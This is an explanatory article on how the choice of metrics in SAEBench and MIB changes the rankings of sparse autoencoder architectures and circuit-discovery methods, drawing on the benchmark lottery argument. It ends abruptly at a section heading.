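# The benchmark lottery in rankings of sparse autoencoders and circuit-discovery methods

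## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the benchmark lottery argument

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network works from its internal parts. Researchers who study language models commonly use two kinds of tool. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler pieces, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A circuit-discovery method searches for the small subset of a model's components that performs a particular task. Both tools have many versions, and researchers choose between them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests and scoring rules. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on eight tests. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

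In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that factors other than a method's merit, above all the choice of tasks, can decide which method researchers see as best. Their examples come from language understanding, image recognition, recommender systems and game playing. The same worry applies to claims that one sparse autoencoder design or circuit-discovery method beats another.

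### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer. The individual numbers often have no clear meaning, and one proposed reason is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". If features outnumber dimensions, a method that returns at most one component per dimension cannot give every feature its own component. SAEs therefore use a dictionary with many more entries than the activation vector has.

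An SAE is itself a small neural network with two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a much longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, all of which the SAE learns in training. ReLU is a function that sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of z, together with the direction in the decoder that goes with it, is a latent. The approximation x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent, plus a constant. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

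loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The loss uses no concept labels. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few pieces at a time will contain pieces a person can understand.

An SAE's width, or dictionary size, is the number of latents it contains. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for L0 values between 20 and 640 at each width. Allowing more active latents generally makes reconstruction easier, so researchers compare SAEs along a whole sparsity–fidelity curve rather than at one point. But good reconstruction at a low L0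 is little guarantee that the latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping one latent for each, which would teach researchers nothing.

SAEBench covers seven architectures, that is, ways of building and training an SAE. Shi and colleagues give longer accounts of most of them. In brief:

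- ReLU is the design above, with its penalty on the total size of the activations.
- Gated SAEs decide in one step whether a latent is active and in another how strongly, and they penalise only the first step, because the ordinary penalty also shrinks the activations that remain.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs make the same cut over a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
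- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero whenever it falls below that threshold.
- P-anneal SAEs change the penalty gradually during training, so that it comes closer to a count of the active latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs, in SAEBench's version, use the BatchTopK cut and train nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.

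Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture on the same 500 million tokens of text, in the same order. They took activations from a middle layer in each of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The collection has over 200 SAEs.

### SAEBench's eight metrics

Loss recovered, the most traditional of the eight metrics, measures reconstruction. An experimenter runs the language model with x̂ in place of x and records how well it predicts the next token. The score is 0 if the model does as badly as it would with the activation set to zero, and 1 if it does as well as it would with x. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activation set to zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The SAE recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 points of loss that zeroing adds, so it scores 0.95.

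Automated interpretability measures how easily a latent can be described in words. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description of it. A language-model judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Two metrics measure how well known concepts are detected. Sparse probing picks the k latents whose activity differs most between examples with and without a property, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent roughly matches the concept. The original test has 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes a variant called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets and was added to SAEBench after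 publication.

Feature absorption is a known defect of SAEs, and the metric of the same name measures how often it happens. Every pig is a mammal, so a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent should both be active on a passage about pigs. An SAE can be sparser if the "pig" latent represents both meanings and the "mammal" latent stays inactive. This is misleading because the "mammal" latent then misses pigs for no apparent reason. SAEBench looks for such gaps in latents that track the first letter of a word. Its plots show 1 minus the absorption score, so higher is better.

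The remaining four metrics concern disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. All four work by changing latents and watching the effect.

RAVEL tests whether an edit to one fact leaves related facts unchanged. The experimenter copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at avoiding unintended ones.

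In the unlearning test, the experimenter finds latents that are active on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The SAE does well if the model then fails questions about dangerous biology. The test counts only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The experimenter then zeroes the few latents most tied to gender (20 in the headline results) and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores, and a score of 1 would match a classifier that learned profession directly.

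Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Each class, such as dentists, has a classifier and a set of latents most relevant to it. Zeroing the dentist latents should make the dentist classifier much less accurate, with little effect on the classifiers for architects and attorneys. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the intended classifier minus the average drop for the others.

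Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight scores into one because they consider any weighting arbitrary. They found that different metrics favour different architectures.

### Circuits, ablation and counterfactual inputs

Circuit-discovery methods treat a language model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The edges are connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that supposedly carries out a given task.

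The most studied example is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers find out which components matter by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and seeing how the answer changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a counterfactual input, a second sentence that differs from the original in some chosen way. For circuit discovery on this task, Mueller and colleagues swap the second "John" for a name that has not appeared, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", where nothing singles out Mary.

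The researcher runs the model on the Bob sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. The researcher then compares the model's scores for the right name and a wrong one with the scores from a run without the replacement. If the preference for "Mary" weakens, the component contributed to it. To test a whole circuit, the researcher instead ablates everything outside it. The circuit is faithful to the extent that the model's behaviour stays the same. MIB's two circuit scores, CPR and CMD, summarise faithfulness over circuits of many sizes.

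One argument for counterfactual ablation is that, unlike zero ablation, it only gives each component values it could really have had. The drawback is that the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. If a researcher replaced a name with a random one, the experiment would identify which components make the right name more likely than the random one, rather than which components produce the right name at all. Mueller and colleagues therefore fix the pairing of inputs and counterfactuals in advance, so that every method is tested on the same pairs.

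MIB has two tracks and covers four tasks and five models. The circuit localization track compares methods for finding circuits. The causal variable localization track compares methods for finding where a model holds an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in a two-digit addition. This second track compares SAEs with other ways of dividing up an activation vector.

### The benchmark lottery

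Hooker used the word "lottery" in 2020 to argue that some ideas win because they suit the hardware and software of their day. Dehghani and colleagues later made a parallel claim about benchmarks. Their central mechanism is task selection bias. A benchmark's designers pick some tasks out of many reasonable ones, and their choice favours some methods over others.

Research communities then reinforce the choice of benchmark, which Dehghani and colleagues call community bias. Reviewers ask for results on the familiar benchmark, so authors supply them, whether or not it suits the question. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They examined papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported GLUE results. Yet seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces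 of text, which suits transformers, the dominant design in the field. Other equally practical tasks might have encouraged other designs.

What a benchmark measures also changes as it ages. By the time a new method is tested, researchers have found tricks that work on that benchmark and perhaps nowhere else. On GLUE, for example, it became common to train on one of the larger tasks before attempting two of the smaller ones. A new method that cannot use the trick is at a disadvantage unrelated to its merit. Dehghani and colleagues also worry that researchers who look at the same test set for years end up fitting their methods to it, though the evidence is mixed, as they acknowledge. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, the algorithms' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed the same.

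Where no standard exists, researchers choose their own tests. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging the lottery, though they say it is often unintentional. Research on recommender systems has no agreed data split or metric, and they cite a case in which the same methods swapped places in the ranking when the metric changed. Work on Atari video games had a common platform, but the rules varied between papers. Some papers used 49 games and others 57, and some ended a run when the game was over while others ended it when the player lost a life.

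Much of this argument is about incentives and would be hard to prove, but anyone with a table of results can test for task selection bias.

### The SuperGLUE study

SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models, most of them transformer variants, on each task from an earlier comparison of model designs. For every possible subset of tasks, they averaged each model's scores and ranked the models by that average. They then counted how many different rankings of the top one, three, five or ten models appeared among the subsets of each size.

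Choosing four tasks out of eight gives 70 possible half-sized benchmarks, which produced 6 different winners and almost 60 different top-three orders. A smaller comparison in the same paper, with about ten of the designs, shows how the rankings change.

| Tasks in the average | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | Universal Transformer | Switch Transformer | Adaptive Softmax |
| WiC | Mixture of experts | Switch Transformer | Vanilla Transformer |
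| BoolQ, CB | Adaptive Softmax | Vanilla Transformer | Mixture of experts |
| BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC, WiC | Mixture of experts | Switch Transformer | Adaptive Softmax |
| RTE, WiC, WSC | Switch Transformer | Mixture of experts | Adaptive Softmax |
| All eight | Switch Transformer | Mixture of experts | Adaptive Softmax |

A paper that proposed the Universal Transformer and tested it only on WSC could have reported a win, even though the design ranks fifth across all eight SuperGLUE tasks. The claim "this model is best on SuperGLUE" therefore depends on the benchmark's list of tasks, and it might not hold for another list that looks just as reasonable.

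The figures do not show that rankings are arbitrary. Almost 60 different top-three orders is less dramatic than it sounds, because 55 models allow 157,410 possible orders and the count treats a swap of two nearly equal models in second and third place the same as a complete upheaval. Chance alone clearly did not decide the first places. Only 6 models won, whereas about 40 would have won at least once if each of the 70 subsets had picked its winner at random from the 55. This comparison is rough, because the subsets share tasks and so are not independent.

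Dehghani and colleagues report an average Kendall correlation of 0.648 between the ranking of all the models on a single task and their ranking on all eight. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ties aside, 0.648 means agreement on about 82% of pairs. A single task usually separates strong models from weak ones correctly, but it is much less reliable for identifying the best of the strong ones, which is unfortunately the comparison most researchers want to make in their papers.

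The paper itself says that not all models have equal odds. In the smaller comparison, three designs (lightweight convolutions, dynamic convolutions and transparent attention) never reached the top five in any of the eleven printed task combinations. The Switch Transformer, which wins on the full benchmark, never ranked below fourth.

The same happens on benchmarks other than SuperGLUE. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models separately on each of a benchmark's 19 image tasks and found 12 different winners. On Long Range Arena, which tests transformers built for long inputs, a design called BigBird has the best average over the five tasks in their analysis. Removing a test of nested list operations puts the Sparse Transformer first, and removing a path-finding task instead puts the ordinary transformer first. Long Range Arena had only eleven models, so a large number of competing models cannot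 fully explain why the winner changes.

This point is now widely accepted. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a paper on choosing small sets of datasets that preserve a ranking, takes it as background that modest changes in task sets can produce different winners. But some rankings are much more stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a study of AI agent leaderboards in which researchers drew 500 random samples of tasks from each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the complete data. The average Spearman rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.932 with 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.976 with 30.

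The two results are compatible. The agent study removed some tasks from each benchmark but kept every benchmark in the average with equal weight. This left fewer examples of the same skills, which mostly adds noise. Dehghani and colleagues removed whole tasks that each test a different skill, which changes what the average measures. For readers of an SAE ranking, the choice of which kinds of test to include is therefore more worrying than the number of examples of each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also cautions that agreement with the full ranking does not establish that the full ranking is valid.

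### Why interpretability is a harder case

Interpretability differs most from SuperGLUE in validity. SuperGLUE's questions have answer keys, so someone who needs a model for one of its tasks can ignore the average and rely on the score for that task. The problem arises when people treat the average over eight tasks as a measure of "language understanding".

An SAE has no answer key of this kind. It is meant to recover the features that a language model really uses, and nobody has a list of them. Chanin gives this as the main reason SAEs are harder to benchmark than most machine-learning systems. Researchers cannot check the latents against the truth, so they rely on proxies such as the eight metrics above. When two proxies disagree, both may measure something worthwhile and the SAEs may have different strengths, as with the tasks in SuperGLUE. Or one proxy may be a bad measure of what it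 is meant to capture, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Sparse probing, SCR and TPP are also limited to concepts with labelled data, such as professions and product categories. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small subset of the concepts a language model encodes, and that the metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. An SAE could therefore rank well even if it represented most other concepts poorly.

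Circuits raise the same difficulty. If researchers knew the true circuit for a task, they could count how many of its edges a method had found. Mueller and colleagues can do this for one model, InterpBench, because they trained it to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification. For the other four models, they measure faithfulness instead. Earlier work had used that term for two different goals. Some researchers wanted to find the components that help a model perform a task, and others wanted to find every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. MIB has two circuit scores because Mueller and colleagues regard both goals as legitimate.

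Shi and colleagues review two other kinds of exception: tests on synthetic data, where the experimenter specifies the features beforehand, and tests on models that play chess or Othello, where the state of the board supplies at least some of the properties a model should represent. Both allow researchers to check a method against known properties, but the results may not carry over to an ordinary language model, whose features may be arranged quite differently.

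Both benchmarks reduce parts of the lottery. Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two tasks that the field had studied heavily and two that it had not, which limits the influence of familiar tests. They also keep a private test set that entrants cannot see. Karvonen and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same data, so differences in data could not favour one method. These precautions make comparisons fairer, but they do not establish that a higher score means a better account of the model.

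Work on SAEs advances through small comparisons. Someone changes the sparsity penalty or the activation function and shows a gain on the proxies, and the next paper builds on the winner. In Chanin's account, these small gains add up to real progress when the proxies are reliable. When they aren't, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

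## How architecture rankings differ across SAEBench metrics

SAEBench allows a fairly clean test of task selection bias because a reader can change the metric and hold everything else constant. Karvonen and colleagues trained every architecture at six target sparsity levels (L0) for each combination of language model and dictionary size. Their main comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, where the architectures differ more clearly than at smaller widths. Most researchers would be interested in L0 values between roughly 40 and 200. That range includes three of the six targets (40, 80 and 160), which leaves about three SAEs per architecture.

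### The order on each metric

Karvonen and colleagues present most of their scores as plots and state a complete ranking only for loss recovered. For the other metrics, they name the best architecture, the worst or a notable pair. Results from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) fill some of the gaps. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they tested the Matryoshka design on the same model, layer and width, using SAEBench's own evaluations. The table combines the two papers' results.

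| Metric | First | What else the papers establish |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (L0 below 100) | BatchTopK | Then TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU |
| Feature absorption | Matryoshka | P-anneal beats Gated; ReLU is last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | Matryoshka, or close to it | Matryoshka beats BatchTopK; all scores are close together |
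| Automated interpretability | No clear leader | Matryoshka is about level with BatchTopK and above many others |
| Unlearning | No leader named | ReLU is comparable to the rest |

The SAEBench paper reports that Matryoshka SAEs perform best on five of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues also count five on the project's results page, but they describe Matryoshka as only "near best" on sparse probing, so it would be fairer to say it has four clear wins and one marginal one.

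On loss recovered, the same Matryoshka SAEs come fifth of seven. Before SAEBench, most papers proposing new SAEs compared architectures only on the sparsity–fidelity curve, which would have given little reason to recommend Matryoshka SAEs. The order of Gated and P-anneal SAEs also reverses, with Gated better on loss recovered and P-anneal consistently better on absorption.

Seven architectures make 21 pairs, and the published descriptions give the order of 12 of those pairs on both loss recovered and absorption. The two metrics agree on the order of seven of the 12 and disagree on five. Even if they agreed on the other nine pairs, they would disagree on almost a quarter of all 21.

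Some parts of the ranking are much more consistent across metrics. ReLU SAEs come last on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, so the claim that newer designs improve on the original ReLU design holds on any of those five metrics. TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU, all developed mainly to improve reconstruction, fall between the extremes, and Karvonen and colleagues found them often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics.

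### How absorption reverses a ranking

Loss recovered and absorption rank architectures differently for a known reason, which a numerical example with the pig and mammal latents makes clear. Suppose a language model represents "mammal" and "pig" as orthogonal unit vectors u and v. The activation is u + v on a pig token and u on any other mammal token.

One SAE has a mammal latent with direction u and a pig latent with direction v. Both are active on pig tokens, and together they reconstruct u + v exactly. A second SAE has the same mammal latent, but its pig latent has direction u + v. This pig latent can reconstruct the activation on pig tokens by itself, so the mammal latent can stay at zero.

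Suppose 20 of 100 mammal tokens are pigs, and both SAEs reconstruct all 100 perfectly. The first uses 120 latent activations (1.2 per token) and the second uses 100 (1.0 per token). The second SAE therefore looks better on the sparsity–fidelity curve, since it has the same error at a lower L0. In an architecture that fixes L0 in advance, such as BatchTopK, the latents saved on pig tokens can represent something else, which lowers the reconstruction error.

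The absorption metric puts the two SAEs in the opposite order. SAEBench applies it to first letters, but the calculation is easy to transfer. An experimenter trains a classifier on the language model's own activations to find the direction of the general concept, and then identifies the SAE's main latents for that concept. On tokens where the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is:

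absorption = amount from other latents / (amount from other latents + amount from main latents)

In the second SAE, the mammal latent contributes nothing on each pig token and the pig latent contributes all of u, so each pig token has an absorption score of 1. The other 80 tokens score 0, so the average is 0.20. The first SAE scores 0 on every token. SAEBench plots 1 minus absorption, so the second SAE would appear at 0.80 and the first at 1.00.

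Absorption can also lower an SAE's scores on other metrics. A classifier that relies on the second SAE's mammal latent would miss one mammal in five, which lowers the SAE's sparse probing score. Zeroing that latent to delete the concept would leave the concept intact on every pig token, a failure that SCR should detect. Bussmann and colleagues found a real case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead. Zeroing the general latent would not remove the gender information attached to "Lily".

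A poor dictionary can also have a low absorption score. SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, suggested that ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than newer designs did. A few months later, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs trained with an improved method had the highest absorption of any architecture. They believe the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents. Dead latents never activate, so they can't absorb anything, and an SAE with many of them can score low on absorption even though much of its dictionary is wasted. The metric had also changed between releases to count partial absorption, so the training change may not account for the whole reversal.

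### What the nested dictionaries change

Matryoshka SAEs make absorption more expensive during training. An ordinary SAE needs to reconstruct the activation once, with all its latents available. The Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B must do it five times, using the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536. Leaving aside an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five squared errors:

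loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose the smaller of two nested dictionaries contains the mammal latent but no pig latent. If the mammal latent is active on a pig token, the smaller dictionary reconstructs u but not v, and its squared error is 1. If the mammal latent stays at zero, the smaller dictionary reconstructs neither, and its squared error is 2. The full dictionary can reach an error of 0 in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every pig token, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing and requires one fewer active latent. Once the mammal latent is active, the pig latent only needs to supply v, which is the solution a researcher would want.

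This protection works only if the general latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both were among the first 2,048 latents, the extra loss terms would not help keep them separate.

Bussmann and colleagues first checked the mechanism on artificial data with a known tree of parent and child features. A standard SAE's parent latent turned off whenever a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. The two designs compared as follows on Gemma-2-2B, at 65k latents and an L0 of 40.

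| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Matryoshka SAEs choose active latents with the BatchTopK rule, so comparing them with BatchTopK SAEs mostly isolates the effect of the nested loss. The nested loss lowers explained variance by two percentage points, increases training time by about 50%, and removes roughly nine-tenths of the absorption. At higher L0 values, the language model predicts text about equally well from either reconstruction. A rank omits the size of the gap, so "fifth of seven on reconstruction" is accurate but makes a small loss sound large. Reports of a reversal between two metrics are clearer when they give both differences in their original units.

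Matryoshka's win on absorption is somewhat circular. Its designers built it to prevent absorption, and two of them, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote SAEBench. Designing a method to fix a known defect is good practice, but a win on the metric for that defect mainly confirms that the design works as intended. The results on SCR, TPP and RAVEL are better evidence of a broader benefit, though some of those gains may also come from reduced absorption.

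### Adding and dropping metrics

Dehghani and colleagues compared model rankings across subsets of SuperGLUE tasks. We can do a rough version of this for SAEBench by counting how many metrics each architecture wins. BatchTopK wins if loss recovered is the only metric. Adding absorption ties it with Matryoshka at one win each, and adding SCR puts Matryoshka ahead. Across all eight metrics, Matryoshka has the most wins, regardless of how the undecided metrics turn out.

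There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight metrics, as with SuperGLUE's tasks. Neither paper names a winner for automated interpretability or unlearning, so I assume BatchTopK wins both, which is the least favourable case for Matryoshka. Matryoshka would then have the most first places in 35 of the 70 sets of four, tie for the most in 30 and lose in 5. If a third architecture also won sparse probing instead of Matryoshka, which the phrase "near best" allows, Matryoshka would still win in 35 sets but would tie in 18 and lose in 17.

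The calculation ignores the size of each win and counts a near-tie as a win, so it is not a sound way to choose an SAE. But it shows that Matryoshka's lead within SAEBench is fairly robust, and that BatchTopK is the only other architecture that could rank first under these assumptions. SuperGLUE's half-sized benchmarks had more winners, though from a much larger set of models.

The selection of the eight metrics is a larger source of doubt. Karvonen and colleagues group them under four capabilities: concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and disentanglement. Disentanglement has four metrics and reconstruction has one. If each capability counted equally, Matryoshka would win concept detection and disentanglement, BatchTopK would win reconstruction, and interpretability would be undecided, so Matryoshka's lead would shrink from 5–1 to 2–1. If absorption does depress several scores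 at once, Matryoshka's five wins are also closer to one finding than to five separate ones.

Anyone claiming that a new SAE is better can check this by removing each metric in turn, then each group of related metrics, and reporting whether the winner changes. If the new SAE wins only when four disentanglement metrics are counted, the claim should be limited to disentanglement.

### Disagreement as information

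Karvonen and colleagues take the reasonable view that the metrics disagree because they measure different things, so nobody should expect one architecture to score best on all of them. This is one reason they don't combine the scores. One user may care about interpretability and another about reconstruction, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and a single number could hide the trade-offs that users most need to see.

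In the pig example, a researcher who wants a latent that fires whenever a text mentions a mammal should avoid the second SAE, since it would miss every pig. A researcher who substitutes reconstructed activations into a language model, and needs the model to behave as before, might reasonably prefer it. Each can tell which SAE is better for their purpose, but an average of the two scores wouldn't help either of them choose.

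Shi and colleagues add that different evaluations support claims of different strength. If a description in words predicts when a latent is active, the latent has a recognisable meaning, but the language model need not be using it. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the latent and observing the output. Automated interpretability tests whether descriptions predict activity, while RAVEL comes closer to testing use. A researcher can therefore learn something useful from an SAE that does well on one and badly on the other.

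The original lottery argument applies differently when a ranking reversal has a known mechanism and researchers can predict its direction from the training loss, as with the absorption reversal. In such cases the choice of metric is not arbitrary, because it is a choice about what to value.

Differences in what the metrics measure do not obviously explain some of their disagreements. Karvonen and colleagues call SCR and TPP conceptually closely related, yet TPP scores rise with L0 and SCR scores generally do not, which they describe as confusing. If two metrics with nearly the same aim disagree, a difference in aims is a poor explanation, and a flaw in one of the metrics becomes more likely. Chanin likewise found that metrics agree broadly about very different SAEs but hardly at all about similar ones. Explaining a disagreement by a difference in aims requires saying, for each pair of metrics,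 what each one measures and why an SAE might gain on one at the expense of the other.

### Starting from an objective

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that researchers kept adding metrics without saying what an SAE is for. They argue that when a score falls, people conclude that the SAE is deficient, but nobody has defined the quality it lacks. They compare the added metrics to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to keep an old model of the planets working.

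Their proposed objective is that an SAE's latents should form a basis of atomic interpretable units. In plainer terms, a researcher explaining a model's output should be able to assign credit to individual latents, with each one standing for a single meaningful concept. They derive five criteria from this:

- Monosemanticity: each latent represents one concept.
- Non-redundancy: each concept has one latent.
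- Completeness: the latents cover all the concepts.
- No dead units: every latent is in use.
- Sparsity: few latents are active on any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

The first four describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth is included because a human reader could not use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if all of them were correct.

Zhang and Wang then asked which criteria SAEBench's metrics track, using 246 of its SAEs. They measured completeness by loss recovered, monosemanticity by automated interpretability, and redundancy by the similarity of latents' directions. SCR had a rank correlation of 0.46 with completeness and monosemanticity together. RAVEL and TPP are supposed to measure disentanglement, but they tracked completeness much more closely, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.71 respectively at 65k latents. Zhang and Wang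 conclude that these two metrics confound disentanglement with reconstruction, since editing a latent cannot work unless the SAE has captured the concept.

Matryoshka SAEs rank first on RAVEL but fifth on loss recovered, which would be very unlikely if the two metrics measured the same thing. Differences in sparsity probably explain why Zhang and Wang still found the metrics highly correlated. They compared SAEs within each model and width but pooled the different L0 values, and Karvonen and colleagues report that a higher L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP. The metrics can therefore correlate highly across all levels of sparsity and still rank architectures differently at the same level. Repeating the analysis at matched L0 would settle whether they do.

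Stating an objective does not produce a single ranking either. In the same data, completeness and monosemanticity were correlated at −0.66, so SAEs that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Differences in L0 may explain some of this too, since sparser SAEs are often easier to describe and worse at reconstruction. Zhang and Wang regard both criteria as necessary, but their framework has no rule for weighing one against the other.

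The objective also suits some users better than others. It was designed for explaining a model's output in terms of latents, and a dictionary with duplicate latents is a poor basis for that. Someone who only wants to detect a concept can tolerate duplicates, as long as at least one of them is reliable. So a defender of SAEBench can accept most of the criticism and treat the framework as one well-specified aim among several. But Zhang and Wang do rule out reporting eight scores with no stated aim and then highlighting the good ones. Researchers should name the intended use and the metric that represents it before they see the results.

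### Giving more weight to dominant latents

The framework raises a second choice, which concerns the average inside a single metric. SAEBench's automated interpretability score samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and counts them equally. Zhang and Wang argue that this is a mistake because latents differ enormously in how much they are used. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

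dominance of latent i on input x = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i. If four latents are active with values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, their shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Averaging over inputs gives each latent's mean dominance. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had thousands of latents each, the ten that fired most often carried a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. A wrong description of one of these would distort far more explanations than a wrong description of a latent that almost never fires.

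The DAME test sorts latents by mean dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 from each quarter. A language model writes a short description of each latent from the passages that activate it most. A judge then uses the description to rank three new passages by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is the percentage of rankings that are entirely correct, and guessing would give about 17%.

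Over more than 600 SAEs, latents in the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest averaged 64.1%. This small difference appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when Zhang and Wang matched latents by how often they fired. Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. An equally weighted average therefore slightly overstates how well the latents that matter most to an explanation perform.

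Zhang and Wang report the quarters separately, so readers can see how the weighting affects the ranking. The first column of scores below gives the equally weighted average of the four quarters, and the second uses only the most dominant quarter.

| Architecture | Equal average (rank) | Most dominant quarter (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 69.5 (1) | 67.1 (1) |
| BatchTopK | 65.9 (2) | 61.5 (3) |
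| Matryoshka | 64.6 (3) | 61.6 (2) |
| TopK | 63.1 (4) | 59.2 (6) |
| ReLU | 61.3 (5) | 60.5 (5) |
| Gated | 59.5 (6) | 60.8 (4) |
| JumpReLU | 57.9 (7) | 58.7 (7) |

Both columns use the same SAEs, so the weighting causes every change in rank. Four of the 21 pairs of architectures swap order. First and last place stay the same, and Matryoshka and BatchTopK are nearly tied in the second column. The clearest change is TopK's fall from fourth to sixth.

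The table supports comparisons between metrics much better than comparisons between architectures, so it doesn't establish that P-anneal, which ranks sixth on loss recovered, is the best overall. All the P-anneal SAEs came from SAEBench, while the other architectures also included SAEs trained on different language models. Sparsity was also poorly matched. Zhang and Wang trained some of the SAEs themselves with SAEBench's default settings, and they report that JumpReLU at those settings had a median L0 of 691. They warn that a better-matched comparison could reverse some of the differences between architectures.

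Whether dominant latents deserve more weight depends on the use. The argument for it is persuasive if someone wants to account for most of what a layer represents, but much weaker if they are searching for a rare concept, such as a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances, because the relevant latent might have almost no dominance. A large share of activation also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, because that effect depends on what later layers do with the latent. Zhang and Wang report the score by quarter, which lets both kinds of reader find the number they need.

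## How dictionary size, sparsity and the language model change the ranking

The ranking of SAEs on a single metric can change with their width, their L0 and the language model that supplies their activations. Matryoshka SAEs lead on most of SAEBench's metrics at about 65,000 latents and the usual L0 values. On several of those metrics, their lead is smaller at 16,000 latents and often disappears at high L0. On SCR, they have no lead in a much smaller language model.

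*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives exact scores for four SAE architectures on the language models Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and the larger Qwen3-8B. The paper mainly studies how much data an SAE needs, but its reference SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, as SAEBench's were, and scored with SAEBench's tests. The training text came from a different collection. The paper reports only one SAE per setting, so small gaps between scores may be due to chance in a single training run.

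### What happens as the dictionary grows

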